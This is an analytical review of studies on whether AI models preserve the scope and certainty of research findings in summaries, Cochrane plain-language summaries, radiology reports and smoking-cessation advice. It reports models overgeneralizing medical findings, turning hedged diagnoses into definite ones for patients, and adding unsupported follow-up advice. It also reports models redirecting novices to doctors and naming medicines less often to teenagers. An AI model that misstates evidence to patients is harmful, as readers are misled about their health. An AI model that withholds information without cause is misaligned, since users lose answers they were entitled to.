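Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 AI summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. They used ten models, four chosen in January 2024 and six newer ones tested in March 2025. They also varied the wording of the request and repeated some of the tests.

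They classified a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained a generic (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a finding in the present tense, or a recommendation. For example, a summary might advise doctors to offer a therapy when the source reported only that patients had benefited from it. Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and largely agreed, with a kappa of at least 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

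Under these rules, changing the past tense to the present is enough to make a summary an overgeneralization. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary adds a hedge, but it still counts as an overgeneralization because the present tense extends the finding beyond the people in the trial. Other cases are more serious. A study of a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb found that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", although performing a procedure successfully isn't the same as showing that it works.

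The table gives the number of generalized texts among summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 were generalized.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
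| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did. The low end is DeepSeek with the simple request (46 percent, against 20 percent for the abstracts), and the high end is Llama with the instruction to avoid inaccuracies (93 percent against 20).

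Nearly all of the increase came from medicine. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts included 33 more generalized texts than the abstracts did, and medicine accounted for 30 of the 33. Of the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals, 88 were already generalized, which left the models little room to add more. Top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so the study partly measured models replacing this cautious style with the ordinary present tense. However, the most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

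Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts. That is fair for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries, compared with 20 generalized abstracts, which is hardly evidence that it preserves scope. ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralize, produced only one more. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

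### Against human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarize new research for expert readers. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to be generalized. The odds that an AI summary was generalized were 4.85 times the odds for a human one (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that broad claims were nearly five times as common in the AI summaries. If 20 percent of the human summaries had made broad claims, for example, the AI figure would be about 55 percent, less than three times as high.

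The odds ratio of 4.85 is also an average over models that differed greatly. The regression coefficients give an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, between 3 and 6.5 for three runs of ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the AI summaries came from the ChatGPT-4 runs. None came from Claude, although Claude models had done best on the abstracts. A different choice of models could have produced a much larger or smaller gap.

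The choice of human writers matters as much. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university media offices may have stronger incentives than Journal Watch to hype research, and the press release studies suggest that many do exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee found that several widely used models broadened medical findings when asked for a summary, while specialists summarising the same articles mostly didn't. But they didn't tell the models to write for lay readers or use simple words, so their result can't show whether plain language makes the problem worse.

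The 33 percent of press releases that overstated a cause can't be compared directly with ChatGPT-4o's 65 generalized summaries out of 100, because the two studies counted different things. Sumner and colleagues counted a change from "was linked to" to "caused" but not one from "reduced" to "reduces", while Peters and Chin-Yee did the reverse. Most scientists would consider the change to "caused" the worse error.

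### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell, from 31 to 24. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

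Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare the effect to the difficulty people have in not thinking about a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction didn't mention scope or tense. A model could follow it and still broaden a finding about one group of patients to "Statins reduce cardiovascular events", which contains no obvious inaccuracy. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

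Other instructions may not cause the same harm. When Belem and colleagues told their five main models to preserve a finding's meaning and certainty and not to hallucinate, the models on average changed its certainty less often. The two studies also found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent. In Belem and colleagues' tests, setting it to zero made the models change a finding's certainty more often, and most of the extra changes were increases. Scope and certainty seem to be separate problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

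### Is a generic always an overstatement?

Counting every generic claim that a summary adds as an error may be too strict. Someone who asks about a study usually wants to know what it means for people now, not just what happened to the participants. Generic claims are also short and easy to read, and sometimes the evidence justifies them. Peters and Chin-Yee accept these points but still judge a summary against what its source claimed.

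Another reason for caution is that writers and readers may understand the same generic differently. In their survey, Peters and colleagues asked 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, to read 18 research conclusions each. A third of the conclusions were generics, such as "People who identify with their nation support government decisions to wage wars." Another third were in the past tense, and the rest had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

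Laypeople rated the generics as broader and more credible than most of the scientists did. A scientist could therefore approve a generic in a summary as a claim about many people, while a lay reader takes it to cover nearly everyone. The defence that everybody knows generics have exceptions is weaker when the readers are laypeople than when they are experts.

Peters and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. They had predicted that laypeople would give higher ratings than the models, but the models' ratings were even higher. They interpret these ratings as a sign that the models associate generic wording with broad scope and strong evidence, rather than as beliefs. This association may help explain why generics are so frequent in AI summaries, but the experiment can't confirm that because it didn't ask the models to write anything. Still, the results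 make it harder to argue that a model's generics are modest shorthand for "some people".

The survey doesn't show that the lay readers were wrong, because it compares groups of readers with one another and doesn't check how widely each conclusion holds. Some of the conclusions may hold very widely. Participants also saw each sentence alone. In a real summary, the next sentence might mention that all the patients were over 60, which would make the generic less misleading.

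### Journalists and models on the same findings

Belem and colleagues' news experiment more closely resembles explaining research to the public. Their judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of the journalists' versions of the findings, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the five main models' versions.

Belem and colleagues call this a check on the size of the effect, not a controlled comparison. The journalists may have had more context and different editorial goals, whereas the models were given only one sentence and had to produce one sentence.

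The choice of findings also favours the journalists. Belem and colleagues kept a finding only if human raters gave its news version an average of at least 4 out of 5 for matching the original. If a journalist had presented a tentative correlation as a breakthrough, the pair might well have scored too low to be included. The models' rewrites didn't have to pass this filter. It's also unclear how well the judge works on journalists' rewrites, because the people who helped to validate it compared findings only with rewrites by models.

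Belem and colleagues argue from the gap that models aren't merely reproducing the average distortion in science journalism. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which had the lowest rate of the five models, changed certainty nearly twice as often as the journalists did. The argument is plausible, but the filter weakens it, since the journalists' rate across all their stories could be well above 23.9 percent. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and instructions, a comparison Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

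### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee reported that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, and their counts for medical abstracts mostly support this. With the simple request, the number of generalized summaries rose from 34 to 50 to 65 across three generations of GPT models, from 51 to 89 for Llama, and from 19 to 31 to 40 for Claude. The exception was ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model in the study, which produced 41. OpenAI had released it only as a research preview at the time.

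Belem and colleagues' 2026 results, which come from a different test, don't continue the upward trend. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 raised certainty less often than the older Haiku 4.5. They are also larger models, so the improvement may be due to size rather than age. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty about as often as the older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

How much a model broadens findings is also a poor guide to how much it raises their certainty. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, broadened more medical findings than any other model in the 2025 tests, yet it lowered certainty about as often as it raised it on Belem and colleagues' scientific sentences. Claude models had the best record on scope in 2025, but Claude Haiku 4.5 made half of its news rewrites more certain. The claim that newer models do worse is therefore best read as applying to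 the scope of medical summaries by models available up to March 2025. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

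## Do AI-written medical summaries for patients keep the limits of the evidence?

Medical reviewers, unlike journalists, have an agreed way of wording weak findings. Under the GRADE system, "may reduce" and "probably reduces" stand for different ratings of the evidence, so a reader can check whether a summary for patients uses the right one. In a blinded trial, assessors found that ChatGPT-4o, given a prompt based on Cochrane's rules for such summaries, described the limits of the evidence more often than human authors did. Models that rewrote hospital documents for patients did much worse. By a rough automatic count, they turned more than 40 percent of the hedged diagnoses they kept into definite statements.

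### How medicine words uncertainty

A GRADE rating applies to one outcome at a time. A review might have high-certainty evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure and only low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were poorly run, disagreed with one another or were too small to give a precise answer. They also lower it if the patients or treatments differed from the ones in question, or if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews of cannabis-based medicines, sets out the standard wording:

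| Certainty of evidence | How to word the finding |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The effects of the treatment are very uncertain |

Each hedge in these summaries stands for a certainty rating. Swapping "probably" and "may" therefore changes the rating, but a program that only counts hedges would miss the change. "Reduces" with no hedge is the wording for high certainty, so deleting "may" raises a finding's rating by two steps.

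Cochrane tells its authors to follow a template for plain-language summaries. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) uses GRADE wording for the strength of the evidence and separate wording for the size of the effect. A treatment with a large effect and moderate-certainty evidence "probably causes a large reduction" in the outcome, while one with a small effect and low-certainty evidence "may reduce" it "slightly".

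When the certainty of the evidence is very low, authors can write that it is unclear whether the treatment has an effect, or that it "may" reduce the outcome "but we are very uncertain about the results". If someone shortens the second version by cutting the clause that begins with "but", the sentence then has the correct wording for low-certainty evidence, which is one level too high for this evidence.

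Pitcher and colleagues tell authors not to report confidence intervals or use technical terms such as "imprecision" and "low-certainty evidence", a phrase readers had told Cochrane was hard to understand. But authors have to express the same meaning in ordinary words, such as "Studies were very small" instead of "imprecision". Every summary needs a section headed "What are the limitations of the evidence?", and for low-certainty findings the suggested opening is "We have little confidence in the evidence because". The key messages at the top also have to give a sense of the quality of the evidence and state whom the results apply to, since some people will read nothing else.

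The guide also encourages using numbers. In one example, 10 of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to stop smoking might succeed, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement or nicotine-free e-cigarettes. The word "might" keeps the figures from making the evidence look firmer than it is.

All this has to fit into at most 850 words, and for British readers Pitcher and colleagues suggest aiming at a reading age of about 11. Their rules simplify the vocabulary and cut the statistics but keep the uncertainty. They acknowledge that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different people and are hard to translate ("may" has at least three French translations). The rules work only if readers understand these words as intended, which is a separate question.

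### How conclusive are the human-written summaries?

Most Cochrane reviews don't end in a firm answer. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of summaries that experts had sorted into three classes. A "conclusive" summary reports moderate- or high-quality evidence that a treatment works, doesn't work or works as well as another. An "inconclusive" one reports evidence that suggests an answer but is weak. An "unclear" one either covers a review that found no eligible studies or gives no clear conclusion.

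| Summaries | Conclusive (%) | Inconclusive (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,405 published until 2019 | 9.7 | 27.3 | 63.0 |
| 213 published from September 2024 to May 2025 | 20.7 | 51.6 | 27.7 |

A model that wrote every summary in firm language would therefore misreport about four in five of the recent reviews. This makes Cochrane summaries a much harder test than articles about treatments that plainly work.

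The share of unclear summaries fell by more than half between the two periods. Cochrane introduced its new template in between, which may have helped. But mostly different people classified the two sets, and the later group agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.57). Mijatović and colleagues report that phrases such as "may help" and "probably works" were difficult to classify, even though under GRADE the first is inconclusive and the second conclusive. Patients are unlikely to recognize this distinction if people who study these summaries for a living find the wording difficult to classify.

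GPT-4o classified the recent summaries about as well as a person. It matched the experts' final classification in 74 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.57, the same as between the experts themselves. So a model from 2024 could usually distinguish firm conclusions from weak ones when asked, but this doesn't show that it would preserve the difference when writing.

### ChatGPT-4o against Cochrane's authors

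Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared summaries written by ChatGPT-4o with the ones that the reviews' authors had published. In December 2024 they took the 18 most recent Cochrane reviews of treatments and gave ChatGPT-4o each abstract with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. They left any errors in its summaries uncorrected.

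Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed the summaries without knowing who had written them. The two editors also completed a ten-item checklist for every summary, which produced 36 ratings for ChatGPT-4o and 36 for the human authors. These are four of the items:

| Checklist item | ChatGPT-4o: met (%) | Human authors: met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94 | 61 |
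| Describes the limitations of the evidence sufficiently | 64 | 36 |
| States how current the evidence is | 97 | 100 |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 75 | 61 |

ChatGPT-4o described the limitations well enough in 23 ratings, and the human authors did so in 13. Its language was also at least as plain as theirs, so the extra caution didn't come with more jargon. Both still did worst on this item. ChatGPT-4o fell short in more than a third of the ratings, even though its prompt was based on guidance that requires a section on limitations.

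The result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The two editors were co-authors of the study, and each rated all 36 summaries. The reported p-value of 0.018 was calculated as if their ratings were independent, although two people rating the same summary will often agree. If they had agreed every time, there would be only 18 independent results in each group, and a difference of this size would have a p-value of about 0.1.

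The AI summaries also benefited from help that the human authors may not have had. Early versions of the prompt led ChatGPT to invent content, leave things out or change the meaning, so the researchers revised it until the output was accurate. Two of the assessors gave feedback on trial summaries during this process. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the human authors had followed the same guidance. The trial is therefore best read as comparing a carefully tuned prompt with ordinary human practice. Someone who types "explain this review simply" gives the model far less help. The researchers mention an earlier feasibility study in which a version of Claude, with a less substantial prompt, wrote summaries of evidence reviews that fell short on accuracy, completeness and nuance.

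An editor could also tick "limitations" on the checklist if the summary had an adequate paragraph about small or badly run studies, even if the findings themselves misused "may" and "probably". The trial shows that ChatGPT-4o could write about limitations, but not that it matched the wording of each claim to its GRADE rating.

Readers' ratings of a summary may not reflect how well they understand it. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, recruited 150 people in the United States, none with medical training, to read summaries of 50 scientific abstracts. The readers rated the AI-written and human-written versions about equally for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human ones. Readability formulas had scored the AI versions as easier. The study tested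 comprehension in general, not uncertainty, but its result is a reason for caution about the high marks that laypeople gave ChatGPT-4o in the Cochrane trial.

### When the source already overstates its findings

Cochrane abstracts describe weak evidence with unusual frankness, which reports of single trials often lack. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found spin in about 60 percent of a sample of abstracts from trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support.

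One of Yun and colleagues' examples is a trial of two breast cancer treatments. The disease progressed slightly more slowly with treatment A, but the difference could easily be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% CI 0.74 to 1.14). The published abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", with results "slightly favoring" it. For an earlier study of spin, researchers had rewritten the abstract neutrally, concluding that treatment A "was not more effective".

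Yun and colleagues used 30 such pairs, all from cancer trials with no significant main result. They asked 22 models, the best known of which date from 2023 and 2024, to summarise both versions for a fifth-grader, a child of ten or eleven. Three models then used each summary to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored higher than those of the neutral ones by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rating, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model.

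Those are large differences for trials whose main results were the same. But they depended more on who rated the text than on who wrote it, and no people rated the summaries. In the earlier study, cancer specialists and researchers read the original abstracts and rated the spun versions only 0.71 points higher. The 22 models, asked the same question about the same abstracts, rated the spun versions 3.38 points higher on average. Patients reading the simple summaries might see a smaller difference than the AI raters did, or a larger one if they lack the specialists' scepticism.

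Yun and colleagues also ran the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The gaps were smaller, between 0.80 and 1.70 points. The researchers suspect this is because GPT-4o, rather than an expert, had removed the spin.

These results show that the models passed on an overstatement already in the original abstracts, but not that simplifying made the treatment sound better. The gaps between the simple summaries were close to the gaps between the original abstracts, as they would be if simplification had neither strengthened nor weakened the spin. Yun and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether models amplify it. The design also couldn't detect amplification that was equal in both versions. If simplifying had made the treatment sound two points better in each, subtracting one score from the other would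 have cancelled out the increase.

An overstatement carried over from the abstract misleads a patient as much as a new one. To correct it, a model would have to detect that the abstract's conclusion doesn't fit its numbers, then depart from it. Several models could detect spin when asked directly whether an abstract contained it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 percent of the time, although the average for all 22 models was 67 percent. But spin still affected how models that were good at detecting it judged the treatment, and telling the models to look for it first reduced the effect without removing it.

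### Answers with no source text

A patient may ask a chatbot a question without having a document to summarise. Researchers often judge the chatbot's answers with DISCERN, a 16-question form for rating health information. They score each question from 1 to 5. The eighth is whether the text refers to areas of uncertainty.

*Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues, 2026) used DISCERN to assess chatbot advice on intermittent fasting for people with chronic kidney disease. Fasting could be dangerous for some of these patients, and there is little research on it. Two kidney specialists wrote 25 questions in lay language, and the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each question twice, at least 24 hours apart. On DISCERN's question about uncertainty, ChatGPT-5 scored 4.2 and Claude scored 4.4. ChatGPT-5 acknowledged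 a gap in the evidence in 84 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 88 percent.

Shah and colleagues also counted advice to consult a doctor, which appeared in 92 percent of ChatGPT-5's answers and 88 percent of Claude's. They counted it separately from statements about gaps in the evidence, so the evidence-gap figures don't just measure that advice. ChatGPT-5's answers were easier to read, with a readability grade of 8.5 compared with 10.2 for Claude's, but they expressed uncertainty nearly as often. This fits the view that plain answers can be cautious, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the effect of simplification.

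The topic made high scores easier to get. There is so little research on fasting in kidney disease that "the evidence is limited" is safe to write in almost any answer. A harder test would mix well-studied questions with poorly studied ones and check whether the caveats appeared in the right places. DISCERN alone can't check this, because a text can mention uncertainty without getting the amount right. Shah and colleagues also didn't check how well the raters agreed or compare the answers with a human-written leaflet.

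The accuracy score gave two points to an answer that matched published guidelines, but only one to an answer that correctly stated that there was little or no evidence. Neither model ever scored more than one on differences between men and women, about which almost nothing has been published.

Both models in the kidney study scored lowest on making clear how old their information was, with 2.9 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.0 for Claude. In the Cochrane trial, where the template has a section for the search date, ChatGPT-4o's summaries met that requirement in 97 percent of ratings. The models in the kidney study had no such template, and probably no single date to give.

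### Scans and hospital notes

In a patient's records, the uncertainty is usually about a diagnosis rather than the effect of a treatment. Doctors have no equivalent of the GRADE wording for this. A radiologist might write "likely", "suspicious for" or "cannot exclude", and each phrase affects what should happen next. For example, a patient may need another scan if pneumonia is only possible, but may go straight to treatment if the diagnosis is definite.

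Du and colleagues' overall figures for clinical documents hide a difference between the versions for patients and the handover summaries for clinicians. With the basic instructions, all three models preserved uncertainty less well for the patient:

| Model | Patient version: level kept / made definite (%) | Clinician summary: level kept / made definite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 / 45 | 43 / 42 |
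| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 / 43 | 46 / 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38 / 43 | 44 / 38 |

These percentages cover only the diagnoses that the rewrites still included. The patient versions included 33 to 48 percent of the diagnoses, and the clinician summaries included 50 to 55 percent. A patient can therefore miss the uncertainty either by reading "you have pneumonia" where the report has "possible pneumonia", or by never learning that anyone had considered pneumonia.

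The patient versions lost more uncertainty than the clinician summaries, even though the clinician summaries had to be concise. This is some of the best evidence that writing for laypeople itself makes models drop uncertainty. In Belem and colleagues' X-ray sentences, by contrast, simplifying usually preserved the level of certainty better than paraphrasing did. When Du and colleagues added an instruction not to turn hedged statements into definite ones, the gap between the two tasks widened. The models still made 34 to 40 percent of the diagnoses definite for patients, compared with 24 to 29 percent for clinicians.

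The instructions differed in more than the intended reader, though. The one for patients also asked for a "respectful, calm, and supportive" tone. Asking for a calm tone could lead a model to leave out a frightening possibility, even one it could explain in simple words.

The automatic counting may also have made more errors on plain language. Du and colleagues explain how they searched the rewrites for each diagnosis, but not how they recognised the hedges around it. Their list of hedges from the source documents includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have". If they applied the same list to the rewrites, then "you may have pneumonia", a natural way to tell a patient, could count as a definite statement. About 35 percent of the phrases in their collection were firm negatives such as "no evidence of", which a model might turn into "you do not have" with little loss of meaning.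 Some diagnoses that seemed to be missing may have been present in everyday words that the software didn't match. Clinician summaries keep more of the original phrasing, so these problems would affect them less. Under the basic instructions, the two tasks differ by only three to five percentage points in definite statements, and errors of this kind could account for that gap.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, avoided part of this problem by making the changes themselves. They swapped individual words in the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports. In one example, they changed "no evidence of" an inflamed gallbladder to "cannot exclude" one. Six models then summarised the original and altered versions for patients. If a model follows the report closely, its summary of the altered version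 should tell the patient that inflammation is possible, and in this example it did.

GPT-5-mini did best, with summaries that preserved the level of certainty in about 85 percent of cases, as judged by GPT-5. But both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better at conveying what the radiologist had found than how sure the radiologist was. When the altered word expressed confidence, GPT-5-mini's summary failed to reflect the change 22 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 percent of the time. When the altered word was the name of a disease, the figures were 8 and 12 percent. The word "suspicious", which in radiology often signals a possible cancer, caused the most trouble, and both models missed more than half of the changes involving it.

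The summaries also contained things that weren't in the reports. Two radiologists and GPT-5 reviewed 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three found unsupported content in 66 of them. Of the 100 additions the researchers identified there, 45 were recommendations for follow-up and 12 were added expressions of confidence or doubt. A patient who reads "your doctor may order another scan" can't tell from the summary that the radiologist never suggested one.

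The 85 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because the two radiologists couldn't agree on what preserving certainty meant. Their agreement on this question was 0.50 (macro-F1), the score expected if they had answered at random with the same share of yeses. GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.52 and 0.54. The counts of missed words also depend on GPT-5, which listed the differences between the two summaries, but they are somewhat more reliable because the researchers could check that list against the words they had changed.

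Many other studies of simplified scan reports don't measure whether the uncertainty is kept. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, patients preferred ChatGPT-4's version to a radiologist's in 63 percent of 2,965 evaluations, mainly because they found it easier to understand. A patient can't tell from the simple version alone whether it has dropped a "possible". In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists and members of the public commented freely on simplified cancer scan reports. The researchers sorted 28 comments under factual errors and 10 under missing information, and a comment about a lost hedge could have gone into either group.

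### Why the results differ between tasks

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. Suppose a Cochrane review has low-certainty evidence that lorvadine, the invented migraine drug, reduces headaches. One summary opens with "lorvadine reduces headaches" and explains further down that the studies were small and the reviewers have little confidence in them. It could pass the Cochrane editors' item on limitations and score well on DISCERN's question about uncertainty, but Du and colleagues would record a lost hedge, and the main claim is two steps too strong under GRADE. Another summary uses "lorvadine may reduce headaches" without explaining why the evidence is uncertain. It keeps the hedge and the correct GRADE wording, but the editors would probably mark it down for not describing the limitations.

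The source also affects how hard it is to keep the uncertainty. A Cochrane abstract usually states how certain the evidence is, and the prompt in the ChatGPT-4o trial included a place for that information. In a spun trial abstract, the doubt appears only in a confidence interval, and the conclusion contradicts it. The hospital documents in Du and colleagues' collection contained an average of almost eight qualified diagnoses each, every one with its own degree of certainty. A general paragraph about limitations could not replace those qualifications, because a patient needs to know which diagnosis is likely and which is only possible.

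Checking every claim against its GRADE rating would combine the two approaches. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues have published all 18 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, and Cochrane reviews normally rate the evidence for each main outcome, so someone could count how often ChatGPT-4o changed "may" to "probably" or dropped it.

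## Does a model say less about uncertainty to a novice or a child?

A chatbot may mention different things to a teenager than to a pharmacist who asks the same question. In an audit of advice on quitting smoking, most models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. They also referred novices to a doctor or another authority more often, and named prescription medicines less often to teenagers. None of these results measures uncertainty directly.

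In the closest thing to a direct test, researchers asked models to explain words with several meanings to a five-year-old, and the models almost never mentioned the other meanings. No published study appears to have isolated how models express scientific uncertainty to children.

### Twelve people who want to quit smoking

In April and May 2026, Yousefi and colleagues asked six models four questions: how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Before each question they put a short self-description from one of twelve invented users. The users were 16, 21, 40 or 68 years old, and each age group had a novice, an informed user and a self-described expert. They ran each combination five times, then repeated the whole set with extra instructions for the models, for a total of 2,880 answers. The results below come from the 1,440 answers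 given without those instructions.

Software searched the answers for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit lines. Five of the six models gave novices more of these facts than they gave experts, and the sixth, GPT-5.5, gave experts slightly more. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven and experts 2.74. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave novices about one more fact than it gave experts, and the gap was about half a fact or less for Grok 4.3 and the two Gemini models.

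The models may have left out what an expert could be expected to know. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to the user's proficiency, recommends omitting the basics for experts. It also recommends short, simple answers for novices, on the grounds that they "can only process context-free facts". A model that followed this advice literally might drop scope limits for novices, even though a limit such as "doctors have only tested this in adults" is easy to understand.

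The fact counts have two weaknesses. The software matches words, so it could miss a fact that a model expressed in technical language for an expert. The personas also differ in more than expertise. One was a lung specialist who had smoked in secret, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer included a passage about shame among healthcare workers who smoke. That answer contained only two of the seven facts, but the confession may explain this better than the specialist's expertise does.

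An emotional detail like this can affect how a model communicates risk. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models explained probabilities less often when the user sounded anxious or the situation was more severe. A novice might therefore hear less about the odds because they sound worried rather than because they are a novice.

### More referrals for novices

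All six models redirected novices more often than experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61 percent of answers to novices and 9 percent of answers to experts. The figures were 69 and 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 14 and 3 percent for GPT-5.5. Age had no consistent effect, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro redirected the 68-year-olds most and GPT-5.5 redirected the teenagers most.

Yousefi and colleagues describe a redirect as sending the user to an authority "instead of answering", but their software only checks whether the response contains one of ten phrases, such as "talk to your doctor", so a full answer that ends with this advice also counts. Many of the redirects must have included an answer, because if every redirect from Claude Haiku 4.5 had replaced one, its responses to novices would have averaged at most 2.7 facts, but they averaged 4.42.

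These redirects make it harder to tell whether novices heard less about uncertainty. The paper reports hedge counts by model, not by persona, and the counts include referrals. Yousefi and colleagues have released all the answers, so someone could recount the hedges by persona without the referrals.

A recount would also have to adjust for length, because GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 388 words to novices and 562 to experts. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' explanations to different demographic groups, divides a weighted count of hedges by the number of words. This measure would show how often the models hedged, but not whether they hedged the right claims.

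### What a 16-year-old hears about medicines

The clearest difference in the audit concerned prescription medicines for quitting smoking. The table gives the percentage of answers that named one.

| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 70 | 78 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 78 | 90 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 37 | 65 | 75 |
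| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

There is a medical reason to treat a 16-year-old differently. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved these medicines for adolescents quitting smoking, and the US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't recommend them at that age. But the Task Force's reason is insufficient evidence, the known unknown mentioned earlier, and not a finding that the medicines are unsafe or don't work. Yousefi and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which counselling combined with varenicline, one of the medicines, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. Although the trial didn't test quitting cigarettes, it makes saying nothing about the medicines harder to defend.

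A model can express this uncertainty to a teenager in simple words. These are three invented answers, with the score that each would probably get from the software:

| Answer to a 16-year-old | Keeps the known unknown? | Names a medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| "Talk to a trusted adult about ways to quit." | No | No |
| "Varenicline can help you quit." | No | Yes |
| "Varenicline helps adults quit. We don't yet know if it does more good than harm for people your age." | Yes | Yes |

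The software gives the second and third answers the same score, although only the third describes the evidence accurately. It could also miss uncertainty that an answer does state. "Some medicines help adults, but nobody knows enough about how they work in teenagers" could score the same as an answer that doesn't mention the uncertainty, because it doesn't name a medicine.

One published answer shows how a model can score well and still leave out the uncertainty. In the round with extra instructions to give every user the same core facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the teenage novice that varenicline and another medicine "roughly double quit rates". The published excerpt has no warning that this figure might not apply at 16, but the researchers shortened the answer, so the warning may have been in the part they cut. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that only human readers could distinguish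 answers that recommend a medicine from those that advise against it. When the researchers read the answers about pregnancy from the same round, they found that five of the models had named the medicines to warn against them.

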